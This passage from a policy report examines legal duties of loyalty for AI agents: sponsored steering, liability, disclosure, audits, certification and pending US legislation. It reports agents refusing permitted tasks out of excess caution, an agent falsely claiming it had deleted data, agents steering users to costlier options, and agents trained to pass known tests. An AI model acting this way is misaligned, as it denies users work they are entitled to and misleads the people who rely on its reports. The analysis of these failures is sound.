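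Riedl and Desai imagine a user who asks an AI agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and pays the higher price because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. The user gets the item within her limit and may never learn that she could have paid $25 less. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai point out that AI companies mostly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that this agent could meet all three standards.

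The duty also removes the need to show that people regret following sponsored advice. A lawyer who trades shares on a client's secrets is disloyal even if the client loses nothing, and a court could apply the same rule to an AI provider.

### Putting the duty on companies

An AI system cannot bear this duty. It is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it has no money to pay damages. Kolt reviews the usual ways of controlling human agents and finds each much less effective on AI. Bonuses and fines would work only if training made the agent value money, which would give it interests that compete with the user's. Training it to value its freedom would give it a reason to resist being switched off. Close supervision takes away much of the benefit of delegating. Many failures come from lack of skill, which no penalty on the agent would fix.

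Cheong, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, add that undivided loyalty to one user could be dangerous. An agent that ignored its provider's safety limits whenever its user wished would help the person with the false expense claim.

Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI published in August, therefore propose a duty on the companies that develop AI agents and those that offer them to users. They think that courts are unlikely to create it under existing law, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent directly, so a legislature or regulator would have to act. The companies would have at least four obligations:

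- They would disclose referral fees, shared revenue and other business ties that could influence the agent.
- They would not let the agent steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- They would use the data the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else, such as advertising or training.
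- For certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services, they would get her consent before the agent acts.

The duty would apply only while an agent is using authority that a user has delegated to it, and only to the task she delegated. Genasci Smith and colleagues take this limit from the 1974 American law on workplace pensions, which imposes duties on a firm only to the extent it performs certain functions. They would start with healthcare and finance.

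A company's directors owe duties to shareholders, who may want the commissions that the new duty would restrict. According to the brief, hospitals and financial firms already have duties to patients and clients that sometimes override those to shareholders. This is a fair reply, but doctors can also lose their licences, and the engineers who train a shopping agent face no equivalent penalty.

A bigger limitation is that the proposal mostly targets conflicts of interest, and some of the failures in this report did not involve one. When wealthy users asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the cheapest flight, it answered with much more expensive ones, though no seller had paid for this and the provider had nothing to disclose. A human agent who did this would breach the separate duty of care, which requires the skill and diligence normal among agents in similar work. Cheong and colleagues argue that courts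 have no such norm for AI agents. Benchmarks rank models against one another, but a judge cannot tell from a high rank how often a careful agent may book the wrong flight.

### Loyalty to clients who disagree

Kolt considers it highly impractical, if not impossible, for a system with thousands or millions of principals to get informed consent from each of them, as a human agent would. He turns instead to trust law, which can require a trustee to treat several beneficiaries impartially, and concludes that AI agents should promote a wider set of interests than a single user's.

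A duty to everyone would let the law take account of outsiders, but such a duty is hard to enforce. A provider that steered a user to a more expensive flight could say that it had weighed her interests against those of airlines, other travellers and the climate. Kolt cites a similar complaint by Lina Khan and David Pozen about proposals to impose a duty of loyalty on social media companies. They argued that someone with sharply opposed loyalties "teeters on the edge of contradiction".

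The duty is easier to apply if it depends on how the users relate to one another. When a million people each ask for a flight, the provider can owe each of them loyalty in their own booking with little conflict. When Ann, Ben and Cara share a fund, a duty of impartiality would stop the agent from favouring whoever pays the subscription, but the three would still have to choose whether it should follow the average or the median of their wishes.

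When one provider's agents bargain for both a buyer and a seller, the provider could keep the two clients' secrets apart and tell each that it also serves the other. It could also tell a client when the other side has a stronger model. The client might then pay for a better agent or bargain herself. But a weaker agent still loses to a stronger one even when both are loyal, and a duty of loyalty does not entitle anyone to the best model.

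### Promising loyalty by contract

A provider can promise loyalty in its terms of service without waiting for a new law. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) surveyed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none expressly accepted a duty of loyalty. The terms generally put the risk of relying on the product on the user, even for premium versions.

Companies that sell software to law firms often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent within set limits. Without that promise, a client's secrets might lose their legal protection, and the firm could not use the software. Greenwood concludes that providers could sell the same promise to anyone as a premium service. The example also suggests that they haven't offered it to consumers because consumers buy the product without it.

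A promise is more useful if someone can test whether the agent keeps it. Greenwood wrote a model contract that sets out duties of loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure, along with a list of permissions, such as purchases of up to $200 from approved shops. He put both into the instructions for GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and gave it 47 tasks. In one, it had to recommend a television while its operator earned a 3 per cent commission on one brand. In another, a customer wanted a refund after 31 days. The shop's policy allowed refunds for only 30 days, but state law required 60.

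Simple rules checked for specific conduct, such as giving the user a chance to confirm a purchase. A second model, GPT-4o, then compared each whole answer with a description of what a loyal agent should do.

| Passed in the April 2026 run | Consumer tasks | Business tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer, as judged by GPT-4o | 33 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
| Gave a chance to confirm | 40 of 40 | 7 of 7 |
| Commission did not sway the advice | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
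| Put the law above company policy | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

In all seven failures, the agent refused something it should have done. For example, it would not estimate the price of a 2018 Honda Civic or suggest a restaurant, because it treated its list of approved shops as a list of everything it was allowed to do. Li and Shi found the same kind of excess caution in negotiating agents. A contract that lists only prohibitions is likely to make the problem worse.

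The test provides little evidence about conflicts of interest, because only three tasks measured them. An agent that let commissions sway it half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of passing all three. The score of 40 out of 40 for confirmation includes requests that involved no purchase, such as the one about the Honda. In an earlier run, the scoring counted an agent as immune to commissions on tasks that contained none. Greenwood corrected this before the April run, and presents the results as a baseline for the method, not as proof that any agent is loyal.

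In one of the seven failures, the user asked which project management tool to sign up for. The expected answer disclosed a referral fee, but nothing in the task indicated that a fee existed. An agent can disclose only the business ties that its provider tells it about. The obligation to disclose therefore has to fall on the provider, and testing the agent's answers cannot show whether the provider has met it.

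### Who pays for the harm

Liability requires someone to pay for harm, which compensates the victim and gives the payer a reason to prevent further harm. With AI agents, it is hard to decide who should pay. In the flight-booking experiment, the booking company's instructions favoured an airline, but the model's training determined how far it followed them. The booking company and the model's developer could blame each other, and both could blame the user for not checking.

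Applying agency law mechanically could also reward carelessness. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much the principal controls the agent, so a company might escape liability by controlling its AI agent less. Kolt suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The answer would usually be the provider or the booking company, since the user can see neither the training nor the system prompt. He would also adapt the rule that a principal is liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent.

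Proving that a company is responsible is also difficult, because the companies hold the records that show how they shaped the agent. Cheong and colleagues suggest making companies liable for some kinds of harm without proof of fault, or requiring a company that holds the evidence to prove it was not responsible. They cite the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which combines both ideas and which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help someone whose agent overpaid for a flight.

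Even a clear right to sue would do little about small, hidden losses. Suppose a provider gains $20 million by costing each of a million users $20. If the chance that anyone finds out and wins in court is one in ten, and the court orders it to repay what it gained, the provider expects to pay $2 million and keep the rest. To remove the profit, the payment must be at least

gain ÷ chance of being caught = $20 million ÷ 0.1 = $200 million

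An audit that raised the chance to one in two would lower the necessary payment to $40 million. Liability therefore works much better when somebody is looking for the harm. Genasci Smith and colleagues likewise conclude that private lawsuits alone would not hold providers to account.

Liability can also have unwelcome effects on what companies build. Kolt warns that if courts expect more of an agent built for a particular field, as they do of a human specialist, large companies may avoid building specialised agents and leave them to firms with fewer resources. A provider that pays for wrongful acts but not for unhelpful refusals also has a reason to make its agent refuse too much. A court could reduce the first problem by judging an agent by the uses its provider encourages, whatever the provider calls it. The second is harder to fix, because a user whose agent refuses to recommend a restaurant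 has lost almost nothing she could sue over.

Riedl and Desai hope that companies will adopt good practices voluntarily and that courts will treat them more leniently for it. When the jeweller Tiffany sued eBay over counterfeits sold on eBay's site, eBay's spending of almost $20 million a year on trust and safety helped its defence. But eBay had reason to spend that money because it faced companies that could afford to sue. A million users who have each lost $20 without noticing are unlikely to sue, so a company has less reason to spend money on protecting them.

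### What disclosure can do

The simplest requirement for a provider is to disclose its conflicts of interest to users. Genasci Smith and colleagues support disclosure but do not think it is enough. It helps people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and another provider to switch to. In the book experiment, a warning and a clear label barely reduced the chatbot's influence. An agent that completes a purchase by itself may not show the user a page where a label could appear.

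Users also can't rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a file, but they were still in the conversation text it was working from. They also cite a study in which one model used up to thirty times as much computing in one run as in another run of the same coding task, so an agent can't reliably predict what a job will cost. Records made automatically by the provider's systems are better evidence than the agent's description.

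People who deal with an agent need information too. Under agency law, a human agent who hides that he is acting for someone else can become personally liable for the deal, which gives him a good reason to disclose this. Riedl and Desai note that AI agents face no such pressure. Their example is bots that reserve restaurant tables for resale. If nobody buys the reservation, the restaurant has an empty table and may not know whom to charge.

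An agent often logs in with its user's password, so a bank or shop cannot tell the two apart. Genasci Smith and colleagues want standard digital credentials that show who the user is, which company runs the agent and what the user has authorised. The credentials would expire when the task ends, and the user could cancel them sooner. A city that received 20,000 letters about a tram line could then check at once whether each person had authorised the letter sent in their name, instead of writing to them all, though it would still not know whether the letters were true.

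Such credentials also reduce privacy, since a seller who knows who the buyer is can guess what she would pay. For many purchases, the credential would only need to show that a real person has authorised spending up to a certain sum, without giving her name. A public agency might need to know only that a resident approved the comment.

### Agents that users control

Another approach is to give people better agents to choose from. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argue against leaving AI agents to the companies that already dominate search, shopping and social media. They want "agent advocates" that answer to the user, and they call for open technical standards, rules against shutting out competitors, and wider access to models that the platforms do not own.

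An independent agent is of little use if large shops and websites block it. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses a model to compare three rules for whether a user's agent may operate her account: the platform decides, the user decides, or the user may choose any agent that meets a certified standard.

Suppose an AI company and its users can spend $6 million to make an agent work well with a large online shop, and would gain $10 million from it. If the shop can block the agent, it can wait until they have spent the money and then demand half the gain. That would leave them with $5 million, less than they spent, so they don't invest. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

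If the user decides, the shop cannot make that threat. But suppose the agent also causes $3 million of harm through fraud and overloaded servers, and that a $1 million safeguard would prevent it. The AI company bears only $500,000 of the harm, so it does not buy the safeguard. Under certification, the company must buy the safeguard to get access that the shop cannot refuse.

| Who decides | Investment | Safeguard | Harm | Net gain to everyone |
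|---|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | None | None | None | $0 |
| The user | $6 million | None | $3 million | $1 million |
| The user, among certified agents | $6 million | $1 million | None | $3 million |

The best answer depends on the figures. If the harm were $5 million instead of $3 million, letting users choose freely would leave people $1 million worse off in total than letting the platform block all agents. Zhang and Xu also find that platform control does better where privacy and risks to other people matter most. A social network, for instance, holds messages from friends who never agreed to let an agent read them. Zhang and Xu's simulations use assumed values to illustrate the argument and do not estimate effects in any real market.

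Certification could itself become a barrier if large platforms influenced the standard or only large AI companies could afford to meet it. To avoid this, Zhang and Xu would tie certification to requirements that others can verify, such as the user's authorisation, her power to withdraw it, records for auditors and limits on how often the agent contacts the site. But these requirements mostly protect the platform and third parties, so an agent could meet all of them and still buy the $450 item instead of the $425 one.

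A provider that is independent of a platform can still have conflicts of interest, because it needs revenue and sellers can pay it commissions. Its agent may well run on one of the same few models as everyone else's, in which case it shares their errors.

### When switching works

Competition deters a provider from serving users badly only if they can tell. Suppose steering earns a provider $5 a year per user in commissions, and each user is otherwise worth $60 a year to it. With the 1 per cent price bias discussed earlier, a year of purchases raises the chance that a user flags her agent from 5 per cent to about 6 per cent. Even if everyone who flagged it left, steering would cost the provider only about 60 cents per user, well below the $5 it earns. If an auditor published the bias and another 10 per cent of users left, the provider would lose another $6 per user, and steering would no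 longer be profitable.

Audits can work even if most users never read them, as long as some do and can easily leave. An agent that has learned someone's tastes over two years is hard to replace, so the right to take its notes to a new provider also matters.

But switching does not settle conflicts between users, and it could even reward the agents that flood landlords with messages.

### Who should do the checking

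The auditor could be a regulator, a consumer body or a private firm. It would pool results that individual users cannot compare, then publish its findings. Auditing addresses the free-riding problem directly, and it is the only one of these remedies that could find a bias nobody intended, such as more expensive flights for wealthy users.

If each AI provider hires its own auditor, the auditor depends on the company it audits. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat had this problem. Factories had to hire private auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. In an experiment reported in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied a random group of factories whose auditors were assigned by lot, received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely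 to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution.

A similar system for AI agents could charge providers a fee based on their number of users, assign auditors at random and have a second team repeat some of the tests. An agent's loyalty is harder to measure than pollution, so the repeat tests would need clear questions, such as whether the agent missed a lower price for the same product.

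A consumer body funded by subscriptions does not depend on providers, but it will have less money than its work justifies because people can benefit without subscribing. It also needs technical help, which the companies it judges are well placed to offer. Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* describes a workshop on loyal agents with people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Visa, among others. Such collaboration is a sensible way to write standards that companies can follow, but it can also lead an auditor to see a problem as the industry does. The people who write a standard with a company should therefore not decide whether that company has passed. A government regulator has more power to demand records, but companies can lobby it, and a new administration can change its priorities.

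Pooling records conflicts with the obligation to use people's data only for their own tasks. An auditor could reduce this conflict by asking for volunteers, since a few thousand purchases are enough to detect a 1 per cent bias. But the volunteers might differ from other users, and a provider that knew who they were could treat them better. A law could instead let auditors draw a random sample from the provider's records and remove names before anyone studies it.

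Providers may also train their agents to do well on a known test, so an auditor can keep some tests secret and compare test results with real purchases. The auditor can also use AI models to read far more records than people could. Kolt warns, however, that these models have the same weaknesses as the agents they monitor, and that a failure would do more damage once everyone trusted the models.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would also require providers to report serious incidents, such as an agent deleting a user's emails against her instructions, to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. These reports would cover only failures that someone notices, so auditors would still have to look for the rest.

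### The rules so far

By August 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI agents and, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues, no requirement or standard way for providers to disclose conflicts of interest. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and in 2024 it took action against DoNotPay for exaggerating what its "AI lawyer" could do. Under the FTC's endorsement guidelines, people who recommend a product should disclose payments that could affect their credibility. The guidelines might apply to an AI agent's recommendations, but it was unclear whether or how the FTC would enforce them. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original took effect.

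The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on systems meant for certain high-risk uses, and an agent that steers shoppers towards a partner can fall outside them. The Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from favouring their own products. This rule is close to the second obligation in the Stanford brief, but it covers only companies the EU has designated.

The most ambitious American proposal is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner published as a draft in June 2026 and which the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) announced on 21 July that he was introducing. It has much in common with Zhang and Xu's certified delegation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, users could authorise an agent to act for them on large platforms, which would have to admit registered agents. The agents' providers would have duties similar to a trustee's over data,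 privacy and security, and users could not waive them. The draft also forbids an agent to benefit itself in ways that harm the user.

Independent bodies certified by the FTC would check the providers. But CyberScoop reports that the FTC could only remove a provider from its register, not stop platforms from working with it. The draft also tells the federal standards agency to write rules for agents' credentials but, as Genasci Smith and colleagues found, does not make providers follow them. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.
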